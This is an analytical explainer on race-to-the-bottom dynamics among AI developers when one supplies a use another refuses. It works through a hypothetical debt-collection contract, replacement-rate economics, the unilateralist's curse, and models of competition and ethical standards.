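# Race-to-the-bottom dynamics in AI when some developers supply what others refuse

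## What it means for one developer to supply what another refuses

A race to the bottom, in any industry, is competition that pushes standards below the level some competitors would have chosen. In AI, one form begins when a developer refuses to serve a customer or allow a use that would be profitable. If a rival then takes the business, the refusal may have changed only which company gets paid. People who expect this outcome often conclude that refusing is pointless because someone else will supply the same thing. Whether this conclusion, known as the replacement argument, holds depends on facts that differ between markets.

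Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell access to AI models of about the same quality. A debt-collection agency wants a model that will call debtors, judge from their voices how anxious they are, and press harder where that seems likely to work. The agency offers $10 million a year. Alder declines because its usage policy forbids exploiting people's distress. Birch has no such rule and signs within a month. Cedar, a young company, has not yet written a usage policy.

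"Race to the bottom" can mean any of four things that may happen next, and it helps to keep them apart.

The agency moves to Birch, and the debtors get much the same calls that Alder's model would have made. Birch is now a substitute supplier. The replacement rate is the share of the refused supply that other suppliers make up. If Birch supplies everything Alder refused, the rate is 1.

Alder loses the $10 million and any say in how the agency uses AI. As the supplier, it might have insisted that a human take over when a debtor breaks down, but Birch now decides that. Alder would bear the same loss if the agency found no substitute, though its refusal would then at least have prevented the calls.

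Alder may also relax its standard if several more customers leave. The standard is voluntary, so nothing stops its managers from removing the rule about distress. That would do more damage than one lost contract, because every later customer of Alder's could do what the agency wanted to do.

Cedar's managers have watched Alder lose business over its rule, so when they write their own policy, they leave the rule out. Outsiders will have trouble detecting this omission, because companies do not announce the rules they decided against writing.

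Any of these can happen without the others. Alder could keep its rule for a decade while Birch serves every debt collector in the country, or drop the rule before losing any customers because of a rumour that Birch was about to offer the service. So a report that a refused customer found another supplier is evidence of substitution but of very little else. Market selection is a slower process that can happen without anyone changing their mind. Birch earns more, uses the money to build better models and gains market share, until most of the AI on sale comes from the company with the fewest rules. Undercutting means winning business by accepting what another supplier has declined on principle. It drew wide attention in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over military uses of Anthropic's models.

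### How this differs from a race for speed

Most writing about competition between AI developers concerns a different problem, in which developers cut testing to be first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, describes "competitive dynamics" as a race in which developers or states build and deploy AI rapidly to gain an advantage, and so become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems.

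Nobody in the invented example is in a hurry. Birch may have tested its model for a year, and the model may do exactly what the agency asked. If the calls harm debtors, they do so because the product works as intended. Requiring a testing period would therefore not protect the debtors, and banning distressing phone calls would not prevent hasty releases.

The two problems feed each other. A developer that races to catch up with the leader gives customers the leader has refused a better alternative. A developer that loses revenue by refusing has less to spend on its next model, which may give its managers one reason to relax its standards. Usage is also inconsistent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* records one comment that competitive dynamics lead to chatbots that tell users whatever will keep them talking, a lowered standard with no obvious connection to speed.

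### Where the phrase comes from

The idea comes from American company law. In 1933 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of a Florida law that charged chain stores higher licence fees. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in part, described how the American states had stopped limiting the size of companies. For most of the nineteenth century they had capped a company's capital. New York's cap for business corporations was $2 million until 1881 and $5 million until 1890.

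On Brandeis's account, the leading industrial states still believed in these limits when they gave them up. They had concluded that insisting was futile, since a company could incorporate in some smaller state that wanted the fees. "The race was one not of diligence, but of laxity," he wrote. In 1892, New York gave General Electric a special charter patterned on New Jersey's law. The governor was acting on the replacement argument: he signed the charter because he expected the company to incorporate in New Jersey otherwise. New York kept losing business even after lowering its standard. New Jersey attracted 1,336 companies in the first seven months of 1899, and that year New York's comptroller was still complaining that firms with their real headquarters in his state had only a nominal office elsewhere.

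Brandeis's term was "laxity", though people often credit him with the words "race to the bottom". In a 1974 *Yale Law Journal* article, "Federalism and Corporate Law", the law professor William Cary revived the argument with Delaware in place of New Jersey. He wanted national standards of corporate governance. The loosening of government rules to attract companies has since become known as the Delaware effect.

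In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern, in which strict consumer and environmental rules sometimes spread. He called this the California effect because other states adopted California's environmental standards. For example, a carmaker that wants Californian buyers has to meet the state's emissions limits, and once it has paid for a cleaner engine, it has some reason to want its rivals to bear the same cost everywhere. A carmaker that ignores those limits loses the Californian market, whereas a company that incorporated in Delaware kept its customers in New York. An AI developer that refuses a customer is usually in New York's position, because the customer can go elsewhere and give up little. A buyer large enough to demand strict standards from all its suppliers would have California's leverage, since suppliers that refused would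 lose its business.

Scholars disagree about how often standards race downwards. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a volume of essays that grew out of Vogel's book, overstates the agreement when it says that virtually all the scholars who have examined the claim that global competition causes a race to the bottom challenge it. The legal scholar Peter Swire contrasts Vogel with writers such as Richard Revesz, who reasoned from economic assumptions that competition among American states would tend to make environmental standards less strict. The broadest review, *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016), covers research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking. It argues that a race occurs only if firms move across borders in response to differences in regulation and governments shape their rules to influence those moves. It finds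 that both conditions hold "only in rare circumstances".

All of this research is about governments, and it applies only in part to AI developers. For the same dynamic to occur among developers, refused customers would have to switch suppliers, and developers would have to set their policies to keep them. A company can change its AI supplier far more easily than it can move a factory, so customers probably move more often in AI. It is harder to say whether developers change their policies in response, since their employees, investors and regulators may press them to keep refusing.

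As early as December 2018, Microsoft warned in its statement *Facial recognition* of a "commercial race to the bottom" in which technology companies would have to choose between social responsibility and market success. It asked for legislation that would set minimum standards for every supplier. It also adopted six principles for its own sales without waiting for the law, which meant it could lose sales to less restrictive competitors.

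### What is particular to AI supply

Training a leading model is very expensive, but the developer pays for it only once. After that, the cost of serving another customer is mainly inference, the computing needed to run the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a mathematical analysis of developers and the firms that build products on their models, includes a version in which a rival enters the market if the customer offers a fee that covers the rival's costs of inference and data collection. A company like Birch, which already has a finished model, has paid much of that bill before the debt collector approaches it. It can easily justify serving one more customer for a fee that would have been too small to justify building the model.

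Changing supplier can be easy for the customer as well. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) counts three major providers to businesses as of April 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and points to the spread of routing software, which sits between a company's own systems and the AI models and makes it easier to use several providers or switch between them. But a company that has built its products around one provider's model may depend on features, tuning and bundled tools that it cannot take to another, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). The debt collector in the example was a new customer with nothing to rebuild, so a refusal affected it much less than it would affect a customer of five years whose supplier suddenly forbade a use.

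Computing capacity limits substitution, a constraint with no real counterpart in the trade in company charters. Models run on specialised chips, and a developer whose chips are all busy can take on a large customer only by buying more chips or giving other customers less capacity. Birch can find room for one debt collector, but it might need many months to make room for a customer a thousand times larger, however willing it was. Alder also loses less revenue by refusing the agency when chips are scarce, because it can sell the withheld capacity to the next customer in the queue.

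Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are often only months apart. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) described the lead passing from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic between the autumn of 2025 and the following spring. By August, SpaceX's Grok 4.6 was scoring essentially even with one of OpenAI's models on a widely watched index, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). With gaps this small, a customer refused by the best supplier can get a model that is nearly as good from a competitor, either immediately or soon after.

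Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it can no longer refuse to supply it, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it outside the developer's control. The developer can attach a licence and train the model to decline certain requests, but it cannot recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) pointed out. Users also don't always need a data centre to run these models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *Open-weight models* in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best AI systems within a year or less.

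The protection from closed developers' refusals therefore depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general capability index. The lag is longer in hacking and cyber defence, where Epoch's October estimate was six to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed Anthropic model from February. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two findings are consistent because closed models had improved since February.

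AISI treats the interval as time for defenders to act before attackers can get the same capabilities without the same safeguards. A refusal by every closed developer could provide that time if a use needs the newest capabilities, but not if older models can already handle it, as may well be the case for automated phone calls to debtors.

### Whether the refused use is harmful

Calling this a race to the bottom assumes that the refuser is right. The debt collector might argue that a patient machine treats people better than a tired employee on commission does, and that a model able to detect anxiety in someone's voice can ease off as well as press. If so, Alder made a mistake and Birch corrected it. Whether a high replacement rate is good or bad depends on whether the refused use is harmful or the refusal was a mistake, which the rate doesn't measure.

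Facial recognition is one example. The Microsoft statement that warned of a race to the bottom also described a police trial in New Delhi that identified almost 3,000 missing children in four days. Microsoft refused sales case by case. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* describes two sales the company declined, one to an agency that wanted to scan the face of anyone its officers pulled over, and one that would have put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House rated not free. Microsoft did sell to an American prison, after concluding that the setting was limited and that the system would make the prison safer. Another supplier could have weighed the same facts in good faith and decided differently.

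Some people doubt that companies should draw such lines at all. In *Facial recognition technology* (July 2018), Smith, then Microsoft's president, argued that elected governments should regulate companies, and that it makes less sense for unelected companies to set rules for a government. This argument is strong where voters can remove the government that is buying, but much weaker in the capital city that Microsoft turned down.

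The disagreement is sharper over open-weight models, because attackers and defenders can download the same model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts his view with that of a critic, Papadatos, who says the benefit is overstated and thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. Papadatos argues that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

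## How much a refusal reduces supply

When a supplier withdraws from a market, the price usually rises. At the higher price, other suppliers sell more and some customers buy less. The replacement rate depends on which response is stronger.

Suppose that each month debt collectors already use AI to make 100 million calls of the kind Alder objects to. Alder's model makes 40 million of them, and models from Birch and several smaller companies make the other 60 million. Alder then adopts its rule about distress, and its model stops making these calls.

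### Deriving the replacement rate

Let q be the quantity that the refuser withdraws, here 40 million calls. At the old price, customers now want q more calls than the remaining suppliers offer, so the price rises. Each extra cent leads the remaining suppliers to offer S′ more calls and customers to want |D′| fewer. (S′ is the slope of the remaining suppliers' supply and D′ the slope of demand. D′ is negative, and the bars remove the minus sign.) One cent therefore closes the gap by S′ + |D′| calls, and closing all of it takes q / (S′ + |D′|) cents. The remaining suppliers add S′ calls for each of those cents. Dividing what they add by q gives the share they make up:

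replacement rate = S′ / (S′ + |D′|)

Slopes change with the units, so economists usually work with elasticities, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Let e_s be the elasticity of the remaining suppliers, e_d that of customers (again without its minus sign), and s the share of the market that the remaining suppliers held before the refusal. Then:

replacement rate = (e_s × s) / (e_s × s + e_d)

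The s is needed because suppliers with 60% of a market add only 0.6% to the total when they expand by 1%.

In the example, s is 0.6. We assume that e_d is 0.5, so a 10% price rise makes customers buy 5% less, and that the supply and demand curves are straight lines. How much the refusal reduces supply then depends on how easily the other suppliers can expand.

| | Easy to expand (e_s = 3) | Hard to expand (e_s = 0.2) |
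|---|---|---|
| Rise in price | 17% | 65% |
| Calls by remaining suppliers, from 60 million | 91 million | 68 million |
| Share of Alder's calls replaced | 78% | 19% |
| Fall in total calls | 9% | 32% |

A smaller developer's refusal achieves less in both respects. If Alder had held 5% of the market and the other developers could expand easily, they would have replaced 85% of its calls, and total calls would have fallen by less than 1%.

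Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the same kind of fraction for oil, where economists call replacement "leakage". They average published estimates to get a supply elasticity of 0.42 and a demand elasticity of 0.33, which imply that other producers would replace about 56% of the oil that one producer left in the ground. They reject the claim that other producers would replace all of it, because that would require either customers who ignore the price or suppliers who can expand without any rise in price. They find the second condition even less plausible for oil than the first.

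Full replacement is easier to imagine in AI. Developers commonly sell at list prices, and a developer with idle chips can serve one more debt collector without raising its prices. If the price stays the same, no customer drops out, and the replacement rate is 1.

The figure of 0.5 for demand is an assumption, and the two replacement rates depend on it. With e_d at 0.2 they would be 90% and 38%, and with e_d at 2 they would be 47% and 6%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments by which developers meter use) that passed through the routing service OpenRouter, found demand inelastic overall, although hobbyists were very sensitive to cost. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) likewise describes developers building prototypes as highly responsive to price and companies that have built AI into their products as much less so. Both papers describe AI use in general,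 but a debt collector that already employs human callers might give up on AI calls after quite a small price rise.

### Spare chips and scarce chips

The easy case applies when suppliers have idle chips they can use, and the hard case applies during a shortage, when they have none and a higher price mostly makes existing calls more expensive.

However, a general shortage of chips does not always protect debtors. The calls to them use a tiny part of the world's computing capacity, so Birch could make room for them by turning away a translation company that pays slightly less. Alder, with chips to spare after its refusal, could then serve the translation company, and the calls would continue. A shortage limits replacement when the refused use needs a large part of the suitable capacity, or when the developer that refuses leaves its own chips idle.

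Chips can be plentiful for some customers and scarce for others at the same time. At the end of November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis then reported that contract rents for two of Nvidia's advanced chips had fallen 10% in November. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips, replied that the market had split, with rents falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips but still rising sharply for large ones with fast connections, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026). If he is right, a refused customer with modest needs would quickly find another supplier, but one that wanted to train a very large model might not.

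### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats different suppliers' calls as interchangeable. If Birch's model recovers only four-fifths as much money per call, replacing 78% of Alder's calls gives the collectors about 63% of what they lost. *State of AI* found many users willing to pay extra for quality or reliability, which suggests substitutes are often weaker. But a model that collects less money may still treat debtors at least as harshly.

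For oil, Prest and colleagues account for such differences by multiplying the replacement rate by the substitute's emissions. A barrel from Canada's oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of emissions over its life cycle, against a market average of 520. Leaving that barrel in the ground avoids about 350 kilograms if average oil replaces it, but only 280 if other oil from the sands replaces it. By the same calculation, if 78% of Alder's calls are replaced, its refusal increases total harm when each substitute call does at least 28% more harm than Alder's did. If 19% are replaced, each substitute call would have to do more than five times as much harm.

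A substitute also replaces less of the lost use if it is delayed. If a collector would have used Alder's model for five years and takes six months to get another one working, a tenth of the use never happens, even though the substitute eventually does everything Alder's model did. Prest and colleagues use long-run elasticities for oil because producers and consumers can hardly adjust within a few months. Long-run elasticities suit a question about the climate, but they would leave out most of the benefit of a refusal meant to give defenders more time.

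Because of switching costs, an established customer may go back to human callers instead of moving to Birch. These costs can also make the effects of a refusal hard to reverse, since a collector that has paid to move to Birch has little reason to return if Alder drops its rule.

A refusal also gives other people information, which can make it reduce supply by more or by less. If Alder explains that its calls were driving some debtors to despair, Birch's managers may decide to stop as well, and a regulator may take an interest. But Birch also learns from the announcement that customers for 40 million calls a month are looking for a supplier. The formula holds the other suppliers' standards fixed, so it cannot represent either reaction.

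### When one willing supplier is enough

Some customers need only one supplier. A government agency may want a single system for a single purpose, and someone who wants a dangerous capability made public needs only one developer to release it. In these cases, the replacement rate is 1 if any other developer accepts and 0 if none does.

Suppose ten developers can do a job and each independently refuses with probability 0.9. The probability that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the customer finds a supplier about 65% of the time. To raise the probability that all ten refuse to 90%, each would have to refuse about 99% of the time.

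A single developer's refusal matters more than this suggests. The other nine all refuse 39% of the time, and in those cases the tenth developer's choice decides whether the customer gets the system. In the other 61%, someone else will supply it. With thirty developers, the chance that one developer's choice is decisive falls to about 5%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies a version of this problem in which nobody acts from greed. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, but will do so only if they believe it does more good than harm. Their estimates contain random errors. If the action is in fact harmful, and each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 0.1 and N at 10, that is about 65%.

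When each member of a group can act alone, the person with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone, even if the average estimate is accurate. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many others could have done earlier. The rabbits became the country's most reviled pest.

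A supplier that accepts what another refused may be just as conscientious but expect less harm. Commercial suppliers also earn money by accepting, which makes it more likely that one of them will. Some may accept while fully aware of the harm.

One remedy in the paper is for each person to imagine being the only one in favour and ask what that implies about their own estimate. If Birch's managers learn that nine competitors have declined a contract, they have some reason to think they have missed something. The refusals are strong evidence if the competitors judged the contract on its merits, but weak evidence of harm if the competitors were short of chips or afraid of bad publicity.

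The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when every supplier has to agree. If a debt collector needs a model from one company, computing from another and phone lines from a third, any one of the three can stop the calls by refusing. A single refusal achieves more in this case, but the decision falls to the most pessimistic company, which may be wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues also discuss a historical objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong to do so. If he had deferred to them, the public would not have learned what he knew. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember lone dissenters who were right better than those who did damage. They also suggest that the people whose views count could include outsiders, many of whom might have favoured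 the leak. For an AI supplier, being the only one to accept what others refuse is therefore a warning sign, but not proof of a mistake.

The 35% figure is correct only if developers decide independently, and they don't, because they face the same laws, read the same research and worry about the same press coverage. Suppose journalists are paying attention half the time, and each developer refuses with probability 0.99 when they are and 0.81 when they are not. Each developer still refuses 90% of the time on average, but all ten refuse together 51% of the time. If the developers always made the same choice, all ten would refuse 90% of the time.

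Other departures from independence make unanimous refusal rarer. Each refusal may lead the customer to offer the remaining developers more money, or convince a newcomer that there is unmet demand. Differences between developers also make unanimous refusal rarer. Nine developers that each refuse 99% of the time and one that refuses 9% of the time also average 90%, but all ten refuse only 8% of the time. The least restrictive developer has by far the most influence on the result. If an open-weight model can already do the job, unanimous refusal is no longer possible.

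### Whether making no difference is an excuse

People used the replacement argument to defend arms sales long before they applied it to AI. In 2014 Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then the British foreign secretary, called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. Applied to an AI developer, it has four premises:

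1. If this developer refuses, other suppliers will provide everything it refused.
2. What they provide will do at least as much harm.
3. The refusal will have no other good effects.
4. It is not wrong to supply something if refusing would leave nobody better off.

If all four are true, the developer may take the contract, and refusing would only cost it money.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", when people were using it to defend selling arms to apartheid South Africa. He distinguished it from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each clearly harms someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers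 go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference any villager could notice. Glover concluded that a very small harm should count as a fraction of the total harm.

This answers a developer who says its share of the calls is trivial, but not one who says Birch would have made the same calls, because then the debtors would lose just as much either way. Glover allowed that the replacement argument can succeed if only consequences count, but thought people who rely on it overlook side effects. For example, someone who refuses to go along with others makes it easier for the next person to refuse.

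Some replies accept that only consequences matter but dispute the facts. Christensen points out that an additional arms seller can push prices down, which lets an oppressive government buy more weapons. This is the demand term in the formula, and it keeps the replacement rate below 1 as long as some customers respond to price. He also argues that a sale can harm victims by what it expresses about them, and that another seller's willingness to sell does not cancel this harm. This second argument seems stronger for a government that publicly approves a weapons sale than for an AI developer whose name the debtor never hears.

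Christensen also distinguishes what a seller could have known from what turned out to be true. Suppose the evidence suggests that no other supplier can match a seller's offer, the seller sells anyway, and a rival then appears with the same offer. The sale made no difference, but the seller had good reason to believe it would. An AI developer that uses the replacement argument without checking whether a substitute exists is in a similar position, even if one does exist.

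Other replies reject the moral premise. In a case that Christensen takes from the philosopher Victor Tadros, a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a passer-by named Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, yet it seems clearly wrong for Jim to accept. Christensen notes that Jim has to kill to get his reward, while in most arms sales the seller gets paid whether or not the buyer ever fires the weapons. Alder would be closer to Jim in this respect, because pressing distressed people is the service the agency wants to buy. Christensen also sketches an objection that does not depend on intention, which is that a seller who reasons that the victims are doomed anyway is exploiting them by treating their bad position as a chance to make money.

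Defenders of the argument can reply that a refusal may leave the work to someone who will do more harm. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013) applies this reasoning to jobs. As a critic on Oxford's Uehiro blog summarises it, if an altruist declines a Wall Street job, somebody else will take it, so the altruist should accept it and give away much of the pay. The critic objects that this reasoning has no moral limit, since it could justify working for the Nazis with the intention of doing the job badly. The AI equivalent is a developer that accepts a contract in order to add safeguards a rival would leave out. That can be a good reason if the rival's version would be harmful enough, and the 28% threshold in the debt-collection example indicates how much worse it would have to be. A developer that gives this reason should be able to name the safeguards.

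The arithmetic supports the first premise only under some conditions. The premise is nearly true for a small customer when several suppliers have idle chips and models of similar quality. It is false for a large customer in a shortage, and where one supplier is enough, it holds with some probability. The calculations don't cover whether a substitute will do as much harm or whether a refusal will influence anyone else, and they have no bearing on the moral premise. Someone who agrees with Tadros could condemn Alder's calls even at a replacement rate of 100%, and someone who cares only about outcomes could condemn them at 78%, because without Alder there would be about 9 million fewer calls a month.

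The argument also depends on treating the other suppliers' choices as fixed. Suppose there are ten developers, and each would accept a contract because it expects another to accept if it refuses. Each is right about the other nine, but the customer is sure to find a supplier only because all ten reason this way.

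## What economic theory says about competition and shared standards

Even if all ten of those developers would rather refuse, competition could still keep them from refusing. It might lead each one to lower its own standard, or make it too tempting to be the only one that accepts. Economists have studied both possibilities, mostly in other industries.

### The case that competition lowers standards

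The economist Andrei Shleifer argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) that competition spreads conduct that people often blame on greed. He assumes that a firm's owner values behaving well but will pay less for it when money is short. Suppose a shoemaker hires children because they cost less than adults, and cuts its prices. A rival that employs only adults has to match those prices, so its owner earns less and becomes less willing to pay the extra cost of adult workers. If the rival was already barely profitable, it must hire children or close.

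The same reasoning predicts which kinds of misconduct will spread. An importer that bribes a customs officer to avoid a larger tariff has lower costs, so its competitors come under pressure to bribe too. But a firm that pays a bribe for a permit it was already entitled to has higher costs and a reason to complain to the police.

Most of Shleifer's examples involve cutting costs, but the one closest to AI involves raising revenue. Universities take on commercial research and sports programmes because the profits help them compete for staff and students. Birch can likewise spend the debt collectors' fees on better models.

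Shleifer thinks moral pressure works best on firms with profits to spare. Protesters can influence Nike, which earns extra profit from its brand, but not a subcontractor that would go bankrupt if it raised its prices. By this reasoning, a frontier developer with a clear lead can refuse some customers, but this becomes harder as rivals catch up. Shleifer is more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct and enforce it better. His paper illustrates a mechanism with examples but does not measure whether standards are lower in more competitive markets.

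### Why competition may make no difference

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) starts from the replacement argument. It models suppliers with moral concerns and customers, such as a dictator buying weapons, who may prefer suppliers without such concerns. Under certain assumptions, the strength of competition does not affect the suppliers' standards.

A simple version needs only a little calculus. A supplier chooses its price p and its moral effort a. Serving one unit costs it c(a). It values the good done by its effort at αW(a) per unit, where W is the benefit to society and α is the weight the supplier puts on that benefit relative to profit. The effort makes the product worth φ(a) less to the customer, who therefore compares suppliers by their net price, p + φ(a). If D is the quantity the supplier sells at that net price, it maximises

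(p − c(a) + αW(a)) × D(p + φ(a))

At the best price, a small change in p makes no difference, so

D + (p − c + αW)D′ = 0

At the best level of effort, the same is true of a:

(αW′ − c′)D + (p − c + αW)D′φ′ = 0

By the first equation, (p − c + αW)D′ equals −D. Putting that into the second and dividing by D leaves

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

The supplier adds effort until the moral value it places on a little more no longer exceeds the combined cost to itself and the customer. Demand drops out of this equation, so the strength of competition doesn't affect how much effort the supplier chooses.

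Suppose Alder doesn't ban calls that press distressed debtors, but can adjust how gently its model treats those debtors. Let a be the model's gentleness, measured in the cents per call that the debt collector fails to recover because of it, so φ(a) = a. Each call costs Alder 4 cents at any level of gentleness, and Alder's managers value gentleness at 4√a cents per call. The condition becomes 2/√a = 1, so Alder chooses a = 4. The collector then recovers 4 cents less per call, and Alder's managers value the gentleness at 8 cents per call.

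When competition is weak, a 1-cent rise in Alder's net price might lose it 5% of its calls. Alder then charges 16 cents and makes a profit of 12 cents on each call, which is worth 20 cents to it once the 8 cents of moral value is added. Making the calls 1 cent gentler would lose 5% of that value, or 1 cent per call. If competition doubles the loss of customers to 10%, Alder's best price falls to 6 cents and each call is worth only 10 cents to it. The extra gentleness now loses 10% of that smaller value, which is again 1 cent per call. Stronger competition makes a high standard lose more customers, but it also makes each customer less valuable, and the two effects cancel exactly.

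Alder can also lower its price by the amount that gentler calls cost the collector. No customer then has a reason to leave, however many rivals there are. The result therefore holds even if Alder cares about the total harm done to debtors, including by Birch's calls, because Birch gains no business from Alder's refusal as long as the net price stays the same.

The result depends on the assumptions that the supplier's moral concern and the cost of behaving well both grow in proportion to the quantity it sells, and that prices are free to move.

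### Where the result fails

The table shows how much gentleness Alder chooses, in cents per call, when prices are free to move, when they are free to move but Alder cannot sell at a loss, and when the price is fixed.

| Calls lost if the net price rises by 1 cent | Free price | Free price, no losses allowed | Price fixed at 16 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| About 10% | 4 | 4 | 1.4 |
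| About 20% | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

When the price is fixed, Alder cannot offer the collector a discount to make up for gentler calls, and each lost call still costs it a large profit. It can compete only by lowering its standard. Dewatripont and Tirole give taxis, notaries and, in some health systems, doctors as examples of suppliers whose prices regulators may set. If customers prefer ethical suppliers, more competition under fixed prices raises standards instead.

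Freedom to set prices doesn't help a supplier that would have to sell below cost. In the last row, Alder would like to charge 1 cent for a call that costs it 4. Unless somebody covers its losses, it has to charge at least 4 cents, and it can keep enough customers only by becoming less gentle. Non-profit suppliers start in this position because they have no profit margin to give up. Dewatripont and Tirole show that where customers want low standards and competition is intense enough, every supplier ends up close to the standard of the least ethical profit-making one. A single profit-seeking entrant can have this effect on a market that had only non-profits.

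The evidence cited for this theory comes mainly from American health care. A 2005 study by Arnould, Bertrand and Hallock found that non-profit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit hospitals gave financial results more weight when paying and replacing their managers. This fits the theory, but financial results are only an indirect sign of how a hospital treats its patients.

Employees and investors retain some influence even in the most competitive case. If people accept lower wages to work for a responsible firm, behaving well costs the firm less, even if it is the least ethical supplier. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore recommend changing firms' ownership and managers' pay, and protecting highly ethical suppliers from intense competition, rather than weakening competition generally.

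### Applying the result to AI

Dewatripont and Tirole do not discuss AI developers, and their result applies better to safeguards than to refusals. Alder could offer a discount to a collector that lets a human take over when a debtor breaks down, but no discount can make up for not supplying the calls at all.

If Alder refuses outright, it loses the whole profit on the contract. Suppose the contract pays $10 million and the calls cost $6 million to provide, leaving a profit of $4 million, and Alder's managers would give up $5 million to avoid the harm. If they count all the harm done by their own model, they refuse, because avoiding it is worth more to them than the profit. If they count only harm that would not otherwise happen, and other suppliers would replace 78% of the calls, refusing prevents only 22% of the harm. That is worth $1.1 million to them, which is less than the profit, so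 they accept.

Competition can push this decision either way. If bidding lowers the price to $7 million, the profit is only $1 million and Alder refuses, unless the extra competition has also raised the replacement rate above 80%. But if the agency has a set budget of $10 million and asks who will do the most for it, the profit stays at $4 million and suppliers compete by dropping their rules. This resembles the fixed-price case, in which competition lowers standards.

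Some developers refuse a use because they care about the act more than its scale. They may think it wrong to exploit distress, whether in a thousand calls or a billion. Dewatripont and Tirole find that competition still affects such suppliers. Standards fall when competition lets each firm sell more, because the profits at stake grow while the moral concern stays the same. If new firms instead divide a market of fixed size, each has less to gain from lowering its standard, so standards rise. A developer of this kind might turn down a hundred small debt collectors more readily than one large government contract.

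### Published criticisms

Dewatripont and Tirole assume that a supplier puts the same weight, α, on doing good however much it earns, whereas Shleifer assumes that an owner cares less about doing good when poorer. That effect is Shleifer's main mechanism, and Dewatripont and Tirole's model excludes it by assumption, so their proof does not refute it. Shleifer's assumption suits AI developers better if their managers become less committed to a principle when the company earns less. Otherwise, Dewatripont and Tirole's assumption suits them better.

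Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, focus on the risk of losses. In their numerical example, customers prefer ethical suppliers, and an ethical firm competes with a rival that has no ethical concerns. When the ethical firm can make a profit, it chooses a standard of 1.75, compared with its rival's 1. As competition becomes intense, the ethical firm's standard falls to 1.11. The need to break even can therefore lower an ethical firm's standard even when customers favor it.

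They also doubt that customers pay for everything they care about. They cite a German study in which a significant minority of people expressed concern for farm animals but would not pay more for better treatment. If spending reflects only part of people's concern, standards will be lower at every level of competition. The irrelevance result would still hold, but it shows only that competition does not change the standard, which could still be inadequate.

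Ponthière and Stevens contrast this reliance on firms with the view of the economist William Baumol, who called it "a rather frightening proposition" that firms should pursue society's objectives by themselves. Baumol wanted the public to decide through the state, as Microsoft's Smith wanted for facial recognition. In Baumol's view, a responsible company is one that doesn't lobby against the rules.

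Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, question whether customers can see what each firm does. They note that Volkswagen's emissions scandal damaged the reputation of other carmakers too. If customers know only the average standard among n firms, a firm that improves its own standard raises the average by only 1/n of the improvement. The condition becomes

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′/n

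Where customers want high standards, competition lowers standards because each firm's reward for behaving well shrinks as the number of firms grows. Competition raises standards where customers want low ones, because a lax firm cannot attract these customers if they don't know it is lax.

That reversal is unlikely to help debtors, since a debt collector can easily find out what Birch's model will do. The pessimistic half of the argument fits AI better, because a hospital that would pay extra for a developer that refuses such work may have no way to tell which developers actually refuse it. Baland and Ferroni mention labels, such as fair trade, as one remedy. They also show that firms that own shares in each other have more reason to protect the industry's reputation.

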